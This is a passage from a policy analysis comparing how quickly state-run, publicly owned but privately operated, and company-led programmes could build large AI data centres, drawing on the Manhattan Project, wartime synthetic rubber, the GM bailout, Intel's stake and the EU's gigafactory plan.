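| Company without help | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Company with effective help | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| State under ordinary rules | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| State with emergency powers | 5 | 18 | 23 |

The table allows a state programme under ordinary rules a year to get money from Congress and 15 months to choose a contractor, which is how long JEDI took. The emergency figure of five months comes from Oak Ridge, where the army chose the site in September 1942 and began building the main plants in February 1943. The 18 months of work is a guess, which assumes that priority for equipment would cut the usual time by a third. If it cut the time by only a tenth, the emergency programme would be slower than a company with effective help.

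Most of the emergency programme's advantage comes from its legal powers, which don't depend on who owns the building. A company given the same priority for turbines and the same exemption from local refusals could also finish in 23 months, without needing Congress to pay for the site. The state would still be faster at pooling chips.

### Public ownership, private operation

Governments have often directed a project and left companies to run it, as with the Manhattan Project's plants. DuPont built and operated the Hanford reactors in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The first reactor started up in September 1944, less than two years after DuPont took the job. The army supplied land, money and priority ratings, and DuPont supplied engineers who had built chemical plants before.

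The government used a similar arrangement for synthetic rubber after Japan cut off most of the natural supply. A federal corporation owned the plants, and chemical and tyre companies ran them. American output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. The companies also had to share what they knew, which would be like making AI labs exchange their training methods. The government sold most of the plants in 1955.

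This arrangement removes much of the hiring problem and leaves construction to experienced builders. It would suit AI fairly well if the state wanted one thing, such as a model for its own use. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single clear goal and the government as the customer. Federal energy research had several goals and depended on private buyers. One of its best-known failures, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, ended in 1986 after energy prices fell. A public AI programme that tried to beat China, serve start-ups and sell to businesses could fail similarly.

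The European Union is trying a version with more private money. According to the think tank interface, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund in April 2025 to support five AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents. The leading private sites were that size in mid-2024. At their minimum size, the five together would have about half the computing power of Abilene, so they would not be among the leading sites even if they were built quickly.

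### Help that turns into control

A government can also end up in charge without planning a state-run programme. In December 2008 the US government lent General Motors money to keep the company out of bankruptcy. By March 2009 it had forced out the chief executive, and by July it owned about 61% of the company. It sold its last shares in 2013. The government got that much power because General Motors would have collapsed without its money.

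The government has a milder form of control over Intel. It paid for its 10% stake with grants it had already awarded, but agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. At Portsmouth, the government may end up owning gas plants that its tenant needs. Loans, shares and power contracts like these could give officials considerable influence over several AI companies at once if those companies ran short of money.

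Whether a government takeover would speed anything up depends on why the government stepped in. A rescue could keep crews working on half-finished sites. Officials would inherit the existing staff and contracts, so they wouldn't lose the two years that a new programme might spend on budgets and bids. But investors who expect the state to take control may stop lending beforehand, and a company in trouble usually closes projects before it starts new ones. General Motors, for example, closed factories under government ownership.

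### When each route would be faster

While companies have money and customers, helping them is faster than building a public rival, but that could change quickly. According to Fitzgerald, the four largest spenders' free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell to $62 billion over the latest 12 months from $209 billion a year earlier. He still expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. If a crash halved American AI investment, $130 billion of public money would add 45% to what remained, and suppliers would have spare chips and turbines. Public ownership with private operation would then be a good way to finish abandoned sites, provided Congress acted before the construction crews left.

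A fully state-run programme makes most sense if a government wants one very large training run and accepts the damage to other services. The best test of whether pooling could save 14 to 17 months would be for a company to train a leading model across ten or more distant campuses. If it lost little efficiency, that saving would look much more realistic. If it lost half its computing power to slow connections, the saving would shrink by about six months.

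Officials could help answer the remaining questions by publishing how long priority orders for transformers take compared with ordinary ones. If a public agency opened a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within 30 months of asking Congress for the money, that would show that the ordinary rules slow projects less than JEDI and Aurora suggest. A court ruling that the Defense Production Act lets the president override local zoning would shorten the emergency route, but it would help private builders just as much if the president used the power on their behalf.
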